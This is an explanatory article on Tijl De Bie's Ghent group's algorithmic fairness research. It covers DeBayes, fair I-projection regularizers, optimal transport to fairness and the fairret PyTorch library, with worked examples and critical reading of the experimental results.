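# Tijl De Bie's research on algorithmic fairness

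## What does it mean for a classifier to be fair, and what has De Bie's group studied?

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning concerned with how automated decisions come to disadvantage people because of traits such as gender, ethnicity or age, and how to measure and reduce the effect. Traits on which decisions should not discriminate are called sensitive attributes. Most of the work is on classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases with known outcomes and then sort new cases into classes, such as "invite to interview" and "reject". Researchers usually define a mathematical condition that a fair classifier must meet, called a fairness notion, and then look for a way to meet it that loses as little accuracy as possible.

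Tijl De Bie, a professor at Ghent University in Belgium, has been building methods of this kind since about 2020. He and Maarten Buyl have also argued in print that such methods cannot ensure fairness on their own.

### The group and its papers

De Bie came to Ghent University in 2015 and leads its Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics (AIDA) Research Group. Maarten Buyl joined the same department in September 2019. The Flemish research portal lists a doctoral grant for Buyl, from late 2020 to the end of 2023, for work towards "a fair, efficient and fulfilling job market". MaryBeth Defrance, also at Ghent, is the third regular author.

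De Bie's group began with fairness in graphs, which are data about who is connected to whom. Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, kept sensitive information out of the coordinates that a model assigns to people in a network. In 2021 they penalised a graph model for its distance from a fair version of itself, the "fair I-projection", and in 2022 *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* applied that idea to classifiers, using a different measure of distance. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, turned such penalties into a software package for ordinary training code. In 2024, "Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness", published in *Communications of the ACM*, critiqued the whole approach, and ABCFair introduced a benchmark for comparing fairness methods. ABCFair also appears in the proceedings of the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2025). Defrance, Bied and colleagues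 (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, proposed a standard information sheet for documenting fairness methods.

### How a classifier picks up bias

Suppose an employer trains a classifier on the records of 200 past applicants, 100 men and 100 women. Each record contains the details of the application and a label from earlier recruiters, "qualified" or "not qualified". They labelled 50 of the men and 20 of the women "qualified". A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label (here, "qualified"), so the base rate is 0.50 for men and 0.20 for women.

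Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The gap between 50 and 20 may reflect a real difference in qualifications or recruiters who undervalued women. Training is the same in both cases, so if the recruiters were biased, a classifier that fits their labels well will repeat their bias on new applicants.

Buyl and De Bie call deleting the gender column a naive attempt at fairness, because other features in the data usually correlate with gender. They use a distinction from discrimination law to explain the problem. Deleting the column avoids disparate treatment, which is using the trait itself in the decision, but it does not prevent disparate impact, which is worse outcomes for one group whatever the inputs were.

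In an invented example, 60 of the women and 10 of the men have a career break on file, and within each gender the break makes no difference to the label. Of the 70 people with a break, 17 (12 women and 5 men) are labelled "qualified", or 24%. Of the 130 without one, 53 are, or 41%. A classifier trained only on career breaks, with no data on gender, will therefore give lower scores to people with a break. The average score is 0.31 for women and 0.39 for men. An employer filling places in order of score would go through the 90 men and 40 women without a break before reaching anyone with one. Real application files contain many such features, which together can identify gender well enough to bring back most of the original gap.

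Deleting the column also prevents the employer from checking how the classifier treats men and women. Nearly all the methods discussed below need the sensitive attribute, at least during training.

### Three definitions

*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025), which De Bie, Buyl and Defrance co-wrote, divides mathematical definitions of fairness into three families. Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people. Causal fairness concerns whether the sensitive attribute influenced the decision, directly or through other features. Group fairness compares statistics across groups and is the most common, partly because it fits how laws and policies on discrimination work.

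The Ghent methods mostly target group fairness, and three notions of it matter most here. In the notation below, f(X) = 1 means the classifier accepts a person with features X, Y = 1 means that person's label is positive, and S = k means the person belongs to group k.

- Demographic parity holds when P(f(X) = 1 | S = k) is the same for every group k. Every group receives positive decisions at the same rate, whatever the labels are.
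- Equal opportunity holds when P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, S = k) is the same for every group. This quantity is the true positive rate: the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier accepts.
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 0, S = k), the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier accepts anyway.

The table gives four ways of deciding on the 200 applicants, assuming the classifier ranks everyone with a positive label above everyone without one. Each pair of figures is for men, then women.

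| Whom the employer accepts | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody with a positive label (50 men, 20 women) | 0.50 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 100% |
| The best 35 of each group | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.19 | 85% |
| The best 50 of each group | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.38 | 85% |
| Nobody | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 65% |

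The first rule matches every label, so it meets equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Buyl and De Bie consider it a crucial drawback of demographic parity that even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ between groups. In some applications, they argue, people would not call such a predictor discriminatory, because it only reflects the truth.

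Accepting the best 35 of each group fills the same 70 places and satisfies demographic parity, but 15 men with a positive label lose their places to 15 women with a negative label. Men with a positive label then have a 70% chance of acceptance, while all women with a positive label are accepted, so equal opportunity fails.

With 100 places, the employer could satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity by taking the best 50 of each group, including 30 women whose label is negative. An employer who always takes the best of each group needs at least that many places and must accept at least that many women with a negative label. With only 70 places, the employer can still satisfy both notions by passing over some qualified women for women with a negative label. Accepting 35 qualified men, 14 qualified women and 21 other women gives both groups an acceptance rate of 0.35 and a true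 positive rate of 0.70, but accuracy drops to 79%. Equalized odds fails in both cases, because the employer accepts some women with a negative label but no men with one.

Adding more places does not remove that last conflict. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus its share of unqualified people times its false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate u, so the acceptance rate is 0.5t + 0.5u for men and 0.2t + 0.8u for women. Demographic parity requires these two rates to be equal, which gives 0.3t = 0.3u, and so t = u. The classifier must then accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it no better than a lottery at telling them apart. The most accurate rule of that sort for these 200 applicants is to reject everybody. The 0.3 is the difference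 between the base rates, and if it were zero, any t and u would satisfy both criteria.

The choice of fairness notion depends on how much one trusts the labels. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both use the labels as the standard for who deserves a place, while demographic parity does not use them. The formulas themselves don't determine which notion to choose. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), a paper for that September's European Conference on Algorithmic Fairness in Ghent, accepts that formal criteria are precise and auditable but argues that they are insufficient because fairness is a human judgment that varies with people's values, experience and setting.

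### Why fairness seems to cost accuracy

Demographic parity lowers the best possible accuracy here from 100% to 85%, and accepting a number other than 35 from each group would not raise it. If the employer accepts k people from each group, with k anywhere between 20 and 50, the classifier wrongly rejects 50 − k men and wrongly accepts k − 20 women. These errors always add up to 30 in 200, and any k outside that range produces more. When the groups are the same size, the lowest possible error rate is half the gap between their base rates.

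That calculation, however, counts errors against the recruiters' labels. Suppose that the 15 lowest-ranked men they called qualified were actually unqualified, and that the 15 highest-ranked women they turned down were qualified. Then 35 people in each group are qualified, and accepting the best 35 of each makes no errors, while the rule that reproduces the labels has an accuracy of 85%. Nobody can tell from the 200 records whether the labels are correct or wrong in this way, so deciding requires an assumption from outside the data.

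In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a paper on which De Bie gave feedback, the user states an assumption about how bias entered the data, and the method corrects for bias of that form. On synthetic and real datasets, it did better than methods with one fixed assumption about bias or one fixed notion of fairness. These results are encouraging, but the user still has the harder job of knowing what the bias was.

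Experiments also provide evidence that unfairness and inaccuracy can have a common cause. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues made biased versions of AffectNet, a large collection of face images with emotion labels, varying the type and strength of the bias. Some versions had representational bias, meaning that a demographic group was scarce overall. Others had stereotypical bias, meaning that the demographic make-up differed between emotions, with women over-represented among the happy faces, for example. The researchers then trained the same kind of neural network on each version and compared the bias in the data with the unfairness of the resulting model.

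Stereotypical bias carried over into the predictions more strongly than representational bias did, although the authors warn that current measures may miss some effects of representational bias. Biased data also made the models less fair and less accurate. The authors think this strongly challenges the assumed trade-off between fairness and accuracy, at least for recognising facial expressions.

This result challenges one version of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The bias in these experiments came from how the images were selected. An unbalanced selection gives a model poor information about some groups, so it is unsurprising that correcting it would improve both fairness and accuracy. In the employer's case, by contrast, the labels themselves differ between groups. As long as accuracy is measured against those labels, demographic parity still lowers it by 15 points, as calculated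 above.

### Where a developer can intervene

Researchers usually sort fairness methods by the point at which they act, and there are three such points.

Preprocessing changes the data before training. The employer might alter some labels, or transform the features so that they reveal less about gender. The employer can then train any standard classifier on the result.

Postprocessing changes a trained classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. Most classifiers produce a soft score, a probability between 0 and 1, and a threshold converts that score into a hard yes-or-no decision. Raising the threshold for men and lowering it for women until each group has 35 acceptances yields the second row of the table. This method is simple, but the employer must know every applicant's gender when deciding and apply a different standard to each gender, which is disparate treatment. Drawing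 on earlier theoretical work, Buyl and De Bie also object that relying only on postprocessing can greatly reduce accuracy.

Inprocessing changes the training, and most of the Ghent methods are of this kind. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's outputs depart from the labels. A developer can add a second term, a fairness regularizer, that grows with the classifier's unfairness. In the notation of *FAIRRET*, by Buyl and colleagues, training then minimises L(h) + λR(h), where h is the classifier, L the ordinary loss, R the regularizer and λ a weight that the developer sets. With λ at zero, a sufficiently flexible classifier ends up near the first row of the table. As λ increases, a gap between the groups adds more to the total, so the result moves towards parity but fits the labels somewhat less closely.

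A method's stage in the pipeline and its definition of fairness both limit where it can be used. A company that buys a finished model cannot retrain it, so it cannot use methods that act during training. A regularizer written for demographic parity is of little use to a developer who needs equalized odds. Defrance and colleagues observe that researchers have proposed hundreds of methods with ostensibly the same goal, but that these generalise poorly across settings and practitioners have trouble finding one that suits their case. The *BiMi Sheets* template therefore has separate sections for a method's place in the pipeline and its definition of fairness. It also covers a description of the method, its other constraints, the use cases on which people have tested it, and further metadata.

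DeBayes, the earliest of the group's methods, also acts during training, but it uses a prior instead of a regularizer. The prior is the model's starting assumption about who is likely to be connected to whom. Buyl and De Bie put the sensitive information into it so that the part of the model learned from the data is less likely to encode that information.

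## How did the early methods build fairness into a model?

### DeBayes moves the bias into a prior

DeBayes works on graphs, which consist of nodes (such as people or blogs) and the links between them (such as friendships or hyperlinks). Its main task is link prediction, which means estimating how likely two nodes are to be linked. Friend suggestions on a social network are one example of link prediction. Many methods first compute an embedding, which gives every node coordinates so that linked nodes lie close together. Unlinked nodes that lie close together are then good candidates for a link.

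People tend to connect with people like themselves, so an embedding of a social network often puts people of the same age or ethnicity near one another. Suggestions based on the embedding then repeat the existing segregation, and a simple classifier may be able to predict these sensitive attributes from the coordinates.

DeBayes adapts Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), a method that Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie presented in *Conditional Network Embeddings* (2018) for another purpose. Some properties of a graph are hard to express as distances. A blog with many links, for instance, has to be near the centre of the map to be close to all its neighbours, so its position can show less about its other properties. CNE instead puts such properties into the prior, as a link probability for every pair of nodes. In the simplest useful prior, each node's expected number of links equals its actual number.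 Many distributions satisfy that condition, and CNE uses the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the condition itself.

Training then looks for the coordinates that make the observed graph most probable. CNE assumes that linked nodes tend to lie closer together than unlinked ones, with one spread parameter for each kind of pair. With the values that Kang and colleagues used (1 for linked pairs, 2 for unlinked pairs), Bayes' rule gives, for two nodes at distance d:

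odds of a link = prior odds × 2·exp(−3d²/8)

Two nodes at the same point have double their prior odds. At a distance of about 1.36 the odds equal the prior odds, and beyond that they are lower.

Suppose a political blog links to 9 of 50 liberal blogs and 1 of 50 conservative ones. A prior based only on the number of links doesn't account for political leaning, so it gives this blog an average probability of 10/100 = 0.10 of linking to a blog in either camp. The embedding then has to raise the average to 0.18 for liberal blogs and lower it to 0.02 for conservative ones. If all the blogs in a camp were equally far away, the formula would require a distance of about 0.2 from the liberal blogs and 2.5 from the conservative ones. The embedding would split into two camps, much as it does when Buyl and De Bie run CNE on a real network of US political blogs.

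DeBayes trains with a biased prior instead. The prior's constraints fix each node's expected number of links to each group separately, so this blog's prior link probability averages 0.18 for liberal blogs and 0.02 for conservative ones. The embedding can then place both camps at the same average distance from the blog, but it still has to capture which nine liberal blogs and which one conservative blog the blog links to. The conservative link has a particularly strong effect on the embedding, because training pulls two linked nodes together harder when the model gave their link a low probability.

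Predicting with the biased prior would reintroduce the bias, so DeBayes keeps the coordinates but replaces that prior with the oblivious one. This returns the blog's average prior to 0.10 for both camps. The oblivious prior is based on numbers of links, however, so it would still favour liberal blogs if they had more links overall. For such cases, Buyl and De Bie suggest a prior that contains only the overall density of the graph.

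The method can handle several sensitive attributes at once, but they must be categorical. Each value adds its own constraints, and too many constraints would leave nothing for the embedding to learn.

### How well DeBayes removed the sensitive attribute

Buyl and De Bie tested DeBayes on two datasets, with 10 runs on each. DBLP is a co-authorship network of 3,980 computer scientists with 6,965 links, where the sensitive attribute is the continent of the author's institution. MovieLens-100k links users to the films they rated, and the sensitive attributes are the users' gender, age and occupation. They compared DeBayes with two baselines, Compositional Fairness Constraints (CFC) and Fairwalk. CFC trains the embedding against an adversary that is trained to predict the sensitive attribute. Fairwalk changes the random walks used to train another embedding method so that they visit under-represented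 groups more often.

To measure how much the embeddings revealed about each attribute, they trained classifiers to predict it from the coordinates. On MovieLens, neither a logistic regression nor a non-linear support vector machine did much better than guessing, and link prediction lost little accuracy. On DBLP, the logistic regression got worse at predicting the continent, but the non-linear classifier could still separate the continents well. CFC hid the continent from both classifiers but reduced link prediction accuracy much more. Fairwalk made gender on MovieLens easier to predict.

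Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), an outside group, found the same weakness on DBLP in *FairDrop*. When they ran DeBayes on this network, a logistic regression predicted authors' continents with 20.0% accuracy, which is chance level for five continents, but a neural network reached 63.9%. Their own method, which randomly drops links between people of the same group during training, reduced the neural network's accuracy to 34.4% and took 50 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for DeBayes. The leak probably occurs because the biased prior fixes how many links each author has to each continent but contains nothing about clusters of collaborators. A cluster whose members mostly work on one continent can stay grouped on the map, and a non-linear classifier can learn where such groups are.

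Hiding the attribute also did not guarantee fair predictions. On MovieLens, both DeBayes and CFC made gender almost unpredictable from the embeddings, but neither came close to the fairness of random link predictions. Although the gaps were small to begin with, this result is a reason to measure and correct the predictions themselves.

### The fair I-projection

*The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (Buyl and De Bie, 2021) starts from the definition of fairness instead of a particular model. It first defines the fair set, which contains every graph model that satisfies the chosen notion of fairness. Demographic parity requires the average link probability to be the same for every combination of groups, so in a network of men and women it must be the same for man–man, man–woman and woman–woman pairs. Equal opportunity applies the same condition only to pairs that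 are actually linked.

The next step is to find the member of the fair set closest to the current model h. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), the information lost by using q in place of p. The fair model p that minimises D(p‖h) is the I-projection of h, written h_F. Both fairness notions are linear conditions on the probabilities, so h_F is unique and has a simple form. For demographic parity, it multiplies the odds of a link by the same factor for all pairs in the same combination of groups.

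Suppose h gives every same-party pair of blogs a link probability of 0.18 and every cross-party pair 0.02, with equally many pairs of each kind. Buyl and De Bie keep the average probability of h, so the projection gives every pair 0.10. This roughly halves the odds for same-party pairs and multiplies them by 5.4 for cross-party pairs. Both probabilities move by 0.08, but the divergence is about 0.025 for each same-party pair and 0.084 for each cross-party pair. Under this measure, the penalty is largest when a model nearly rules out links that would be possible under a fair model.

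Training then minimises

D(data‖h) + γ·D(h_F‖h)

The first term is the usual loss, and the second is the fairness regularizer, weighted by γ. The trained model is still h, which the regularizer pulls towards the fair set without forcing it all the way in. Because h changes during training, the projection must be recomputed at every step.

The regularizer works with any model that outputs link probabilities. Buyl and De Bie set γ to 100 and tested the regularizer on four models: a maximum-entropy model that uses only each node's number of links, a model that takes dot products of learned coordinates, CNE, and a graph neural network. The datasets were the political blogs (with party as the sensitive attribute), MovieLens (age, in seven brackets) and a Facebook friendship network (gender). The table gives averages over ten runs for CNE and its variants. Each cell lists the AUROC for link prediction,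 the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap, in that order. A gap is the largest difference between any two combinations of groups, so a smaller gap is fairer.

| Method | Political blogs, party | MovieLens, age | Facebook, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNE | 0.962 / 0.077 / 0.226 | 0.906 / 0.046 / 0.119 | 0.982 / 0.001 / 0.084 |
| DeBayes | 0.937 / 0.012 / 0.065 | 0.921 / 0.062 / 0.122 | 0.981 / 0.001 / 0.087 |
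| CNE, demographic parity regularizer | 0.882 / 0.010 / 0.151 | 0.915 / 0.013 / 0.081 | 0.976 / 0.004 / 0.031 |
| CNE, equal opportunity regularizer | 0.959 / 0.064 / 0.043 | 0.913 / 0.028 / 0.071 | 0.980 / 0.004 / 0.006 |

On the political blogs, the equal opportunity regularizer cut CNE's gap from 0.226 to 0.043 with almost no loss of accuracy. Enforcing demographic parity on the same data lowered the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.882 for CNE and from 0.891 to 0.775 for the graph neural network. The drop again comes from unequal base rates, since blogs mostly link within their own party. Where the demographic parity gap was already small, as on Facebook, the regularizer sometimes made it slightly larger.

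The regularizer also slowed training considerably. On the political blogs data, CNE took 105 seconds without a regularizer, 286 with the one for equal opportunity and 574 with the one for demographic parity. The maximum-entropy model's training time rose from 14 seconds to 707 in its slowest variant. DeBayes took 98 seconds. Much of the extra time goes into the projection, but Buyl and De Bie found that computing it from a fairly small sample of the pairs gives a good estimate of the divergence.

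### Did DeBayes fail its second test?

In the text of the 2021 paper, Buyl and De Bie write that DeBayes did not improve fairness over CNE. The results in their appendix, shown in the table above, support this for MovieLens and Facebook but contradict it for the political blogs. On the blogs, DeBayes reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.077 to 0.012 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.226 to 0.065. It was the better choice for demographic parity on this network, because it nearly matched the demographic parity regularizer on that measure and had a higher AUROC, 0.937 against 0.882.

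The remaining dataset is MovieLens, where the 2020 experiments had found an improvement. Those experiments measured the fairness of predictions with respect to gender, while the 2021 experiments used age. There were seven age brackets instead of two genders, so the most extreme pair of brackets determined the gap. The basic formulas were the same, but in 2021 Buyl and De Bie gave unlinked pairs more weight in the demographic parity gap because the test set contained too few of them. They also rewrote the code for CNE and trained it for fewer rounds. The results therefore neither directly contradict nor replicate each other.

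The amount of group information in the original embedding probably matters more than these details. A logistic regression could predict a blog's party from the CNE embedding with an AUROC of 0.979, and DeBayes reduced that to 0.699. Before any correction, the AUROC was only 0.547 for age on MovieLens and 0.601 for gender on Facebook, so DeBayes had little to remove. The regularizer, which acts directly on the predictions, could still cut the equal opportunity gap on Facebook from 0.084 to 0.006, compared with 0.087 for DeBayes.

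All these gaps compare average probabilities, but people who use a recommender see only the top of a ranked list. Buyl and De Bie give the example of a model that scores favoured pairs at 0.9 and other pairs at 0.5, a gap of 0.4. Lowering the favoured scores to 0.6 reduces the gap to 0.1, but every favoured pair still ranks above every other pair. They added a rank-based measure, found that it correlated strongly with the ordinary gap, and concluded that the ordinary gap was adequate. However, the two measures sometimes disagree. On the political blogs, the maximum-entropy model had a smaller gap than CNE with the demographic parity regularizer (0.004 against 0.010) but a worse rank score (0.617 against 0.577, where 0.5 means no separation).

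Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, also criticise demographic parity in link prediction for ignoring the order of the list. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, reproduced the finding after correcting errors in the released code. Mattos and colleagues also object to studies that group man–man and woman–woman pairs together as "same group", because the average can hide a disadvantage for women. The Ghent definition avoids this problem by comparing all three combinations separately. The objection about ranking still applies to it, though the 2020 experiments included a measure based on the top recommendations, and DeBayes did better on that measure too.

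Projection onto a fairness constraint is still used for graphs. *FairProp* (2026) builds the projection into the layers of a graph neural network and reports a demographic parity gap near zero in link prediction.

### Optimal Transport to Fairness

The I-projection uses people's groups and scores but ignores their other features. It treats two applicants with the same group and score alike, however similar or different their files are. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) also measures unfairness as distance to the fair set, but it works with ordinary classifiers instead of graphs and uses a distance that takes people's features into account.

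Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another with the least work, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Here the quantity is the score. Let h_i be person i's soft score, C_ij the distance between the features of persons i and j (without the sensitive ones), and P_ij the amount of score that moves from i to j. The Optimal Transport to Fairness (OTF) cost is

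OTF(h) = min Σ C_ij P_ij

where the minimum is over all plans P that start from the scores h and end in scores that satisfy the fairness notion. A plan only moves score around, so the total stays the same.

If a man has a score of 0.8 and a woman has a score of 0.2, demographic parity on soft scores requires 0.5 for each, so 0.3 has to move from him to her. The cost is 0.3 times the distance between them, which is 0.03 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.6 at a distance of 2.

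This fits poorly with the motive Buyl and De Bie give in their introduction. They want a regularizer to give more weight to people with similar features but very different scores, but the cost is lowest for those people, and the regularizer pushes least to close the gap between their scores. Later in the paper, they give a different rationale, that a classifier should count as more unfair if repairing it means moving scores between very dissimilar people. The formula fits this second rationale, because it measures how hard the unfairness is to repair rather than how unjustified it is.

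The transport does concentrate on similar people in a weaker sense. Suppose there is a second man and woman, also with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, who are three times as far apart as the first two, and the two pairs are far from each other. Demographic parity requires only equal group averages, so the optimal plan moves 0.6 from the first man to the first woman and leaves the second pair alone. But this gives the first man 0.2 and the first woman 0.8, which reverses the inequality between them instead of removing it.

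### Making the cost usable in training

Training adjusts a model by following gradients, but the solution of this minimisation problem can jump when the scores change slightly. Buyl and De Bie apply entropic smoothing, a standard technique in optimal transport. They subtract ε times the entropy of the plan from the cost, which favours plans that spread the score over many routes and makes the solution change smoothly with the scores.

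With smoothing, however, even a perfectly fair classifier has a nonzero cost, because the smoothed plan moves score around even when nothing needs repair. To correct for this, they subtract a second smoothed cost, computed by allowing the end result to be as unfair as the classifier already is. For a fair classifier the two problems are identical, so the difference is zero. But an unfair classifier can also get a zero if the plan in the second problem happens to end in fair scores.

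The regularizer's effect depended on ε. At 0.001, the value used in the main experiments, training made the score distributions of men and women more alike. At 0.1 and 1, it pushed scores towards the extremes without making them look fair. At 10, the regularizer had no visible effect.

### Results on four datasets

Buyl and De Bie trained logistic regression classifiers on four common fairness datasets of 41,000 to 61,000 people each. The classifiers predicted whether someone has a high income (Adult dataset, with sex and race as sensitive attributes), would take up a bank's offer (Bank, age), has a prestigious occupation (Dutch census, sex) or would be readmitted to hospital (Diabetes, gender). They compared OTF with Norm, a simple regularizer that adds up the violations of the fairness conditions, and with an earlier transport method that brings the groups' score distributions together.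 They measured unfairness as the correlation between soft scores and the sensitive attribute, computed within each label class for equalized odds.

OTF did about as well as the baselines on demographic parity across all four datasets. For equalized odds, it balanced fairness and AUROC clearly better than Norm on Adult, and better on Diabetes. The test results on Bank were too noisy to separate the methods, and no method stood out on the Dutch census, where Buyl and De Bie suspect that equalized odds is easy to satisfy.

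The evidence for an advantage is therefore limited to one fairness notion, mainly two datasets, and one competitor, since the earlier transport method cannot target equalized odds. Buyl and De Bie suggest that OTF gains from exchanging scores between similar people, who are easier to find among those with the same label. That is plausible, but every experiment measured distance between features in the same way. A run with all distances equal would have shown how much of the gain comes from similarity.

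OTF is more flexible than the earlier transport method. It handled sex and race together on the Adult dataset, and age as a continuous number on the Bank dataset. It also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every person in a training batch with every other. The work therefore grows with the square of the batch size. With the batches of 1,000 used in these experiments, OTF compares a million pairs per batch, while Norm needs a few thousand operations.

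## How does fairret work, and how well?

The regularizers described so far came from separate research projects, each with its own target. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie next built fairret, a library that turns such regularizers into interchangeable components for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training neural networks.

PyTorch trains a network in many small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of records, computes the loss and calculates how to change the model's parameters to lower it. A "fairret" is a function that returns a number measuring the unfairness of the model's outputs on that batch. The developer multiplies this number by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss, which gives the L(h) + λR(h) described earlier. Buyl and colleagues point out that older toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 are designed for models that they can retrain at will.

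In fairret's *Simple Pipeline*, a worked example from the documentation, a small network predicts which of 22,268 people in Alabama have a high income. Adding one line of code, with λ at 0.1, narrows the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 6.8 percentage points to 1.9. The example computes both gaps on the training data, so it is better evidence of how easy the library is to use than of how well it works on new people.

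### One formula for many fairness notions

fairret writes the statistic that a group fairness notion compares as a ratio, here for group k:

γ(k; h) = E[S_k(α₀ + h(X)β₀)] / E[S_k(α₁ + h(X)β₁)]

Here E is the average over everyone, S_k is 1 for members of group k and 0 for others, and h(X) is the model's output. The four functions α₀, β₀, α₁ and β₁ can depend on a person's features and label, but not on the group or the model. These statistics are called linear-fractional because the numerator and denominator are both linear in the model's output. The table gives two examples.

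| Fairness notion | Statistic | α₀ | β₀ | α₁ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | Precision: the share of accepted people whose label is positive | 0 | Y | 0 | 1 |

Buyl and colleagues list eight notions that fit the formula, and a developer can add another by writing its four functions. Equalized odds combines two of the eight.

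Demographic parity has β₁ = 0, so the model's output appears only in the numerator of the fraction. Equal acceptance rates are then a linear condition on the outputs, so any mixture of two fair models is also fair, which makes it easy to find the nearest fair model. In predictive parity, the output also appears in the denominator, and a mixture of two fair models can be unfair. For example, one model might have a precision of 0.5 for both men and women, and another a precision of 1 for both. If the first accepts mostly men and the second mostly women, their mixture is more precise for women.

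Buyl and colleagues get around this by requiring the statistic to equal a fixed number c in every group. Multiplying out the fraction for predictive parity then gives

E[S_k h(X)(Y − c)] = 0

which is linear in h. Suppose the employer from the opening example accepts the best 50 of each group. All 50 men have a positive label, but only 20 of the 50 women do, so precision is 1.00 for men, 0.40 for women and 0.70 overall. With c = 0.70, every accepted person with a positive label counts for +0.3 and every accepted person with a negative label for −0.7. The men add up to +15 and the women to −15, and both totals have to be zero. If the employer keeps everyone with a positive label, that means accepting about 9 women with a negative label instead of 30, and about 21 such men instead of none.

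The projection terms in fairret set c to the current model's overall value and update it as the model changes. A model that is already fair therefore receives no penalty. Buyl and colleagues have no proof that training with a moving c converges, but report that it works well in practice.

### Violation terms and projection terms

The library has two families of regularizers. Violation terms start from the relative gap between each group's statistic and the overall one:

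v_k = |γ(k; h) / γ̄(h) − 1|

If a model gives every man a score of 0.5 and every woman 0.2, and there are equally many of each, the overall rate is 0.35. Both groups are 0.15 away from it, so v is 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43 for each. Dividing by the overall rate prevents the model from lowering the penalty by scaling down every score. Halving the scores to 0.25 and 0.10 would leave both violations at 0.43.

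The Norm term measures the size of the whole list of violations. According to fairret's *Loss Functions*, the library adds them up by default, which gives 0.86 here. SmoothMax approximates the largest violation with log Σ exp(v_k) − log d, where d is the number of groups, and gives 0.43.

Projection terms measure how far the model is from the fair set, like the fair I-projection. The computation has two steps:

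1. The program holds the model h fixed and uses a standard solver to find f*, the closest set of scores that satisfies the fairness notion at c.
2. It then holds f* fixed, computes the distance between f* and h, and uses the gradient of that distance to update the model.

In the example, f* gives everybody 0.35. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original score is about 0.046 for each man and 0.061 for each woman, with a mean of about 0.053. Holding f* fixed in step 2 makes the code much simpler, but ignores that f* would change if h changed. The solver stops after ten iterations by default. In a test on income data, this was much faster than solving the problem more fully, and the trained model was slightly fairer.

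The two families push on individual scores differently. Suppose that half the men score 0.8 and the other half 0.2, which still averages 0.5. A violation term for demographic parity depends only on the men's average, so it pushes all their scores down equally hard. The Kullback-Leibler projection to an average of 0.35 gives the men targets of about 0.61 and 0.09, and the projection term pushes the higher scores down about 1.7 times as hard as the lower ones. A projection term therefore contains more information about which scores to change.

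### Several attributes, and continuous ones

To handle both gender and ethnicity, the developer puts their columns side by side, and fairret compares each group's statistic with the overall statistic. This checks each attribute separately, so it can miss discrimination against a combined group such as black women.

Besides 0 or 1, the entries in those columns can be probabilities, for instance when another classifier has guessed people's gender, or other numbers such as age. With age, the statistic for demographic parity becomes an average score in which older people count more, and fairness requires it to equal the ordinary average. Buyl and colleagues call this a weaker form of fairness because it detects only linear effects. If three people aged 20, 40 and 60 have scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.4, and the age-weighted average is also (20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.2)/120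 = 0.4. The model passes, although it strongly favours the 40-year-old.

### The first experiments

Buyl and colleagues presented fairret at a 2024 conference with experiments on four datasets. The tasks were to predict who would take up a bank's deposit offer, default on a credit card, get into law school or earn more than $50,000 a year. Each dataset had at least two sensitive attributes. The classifier was a neural network that did not receive those attributes as input. The researchers repeated the training for every setting with 10 random seeds (5, according to an appendix).

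They compared fairret with three other regularizers. Two of these, Prejudice Remover and HSIC, penalise statistical dependence between scores and the sensitive attribute. The third, an adversarial method, penalises the model if a second network can work out the attribute.

On demographic parity and equal opportunity, both SmoothMax and the Kullback-Leibler projection greatly reduced unfairness with little loss of AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The projection did clearly better than SmoothMax. The three baselines did worse, but the main comparison put them at a disadvantage because it measured unfairness across all sensitive attributes, and they accept only one. Buyl and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single attribute, and the projection still had the best trade-off between fairness and AUROC for demographic parity.

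All the methods did poorly on predictive parity and on treatment equality, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be equal across groups. SmoothMax was the most consistent and never increased the violation. The projection usually made both fairness and AUROC worse. Buyl and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to overfitting, because SmoothMax reduced unfairness more reliably on the training data than on the test data. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the projection's failure, since it did about as poorly on the training data. The formula can express these notions as a training objective, but the experiments give little reason to expect that training will achieve them.

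### The library today

The package's page lists 0.1.3 as the latest version. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, that version was released on 26 April 2024, and the last code change as of August 2025 was on 23 July 2024. The fairret documentation still describes the project as "under active development". Besides the three distances for projection terms in the paper, the library now includes total variation and chi-squared.

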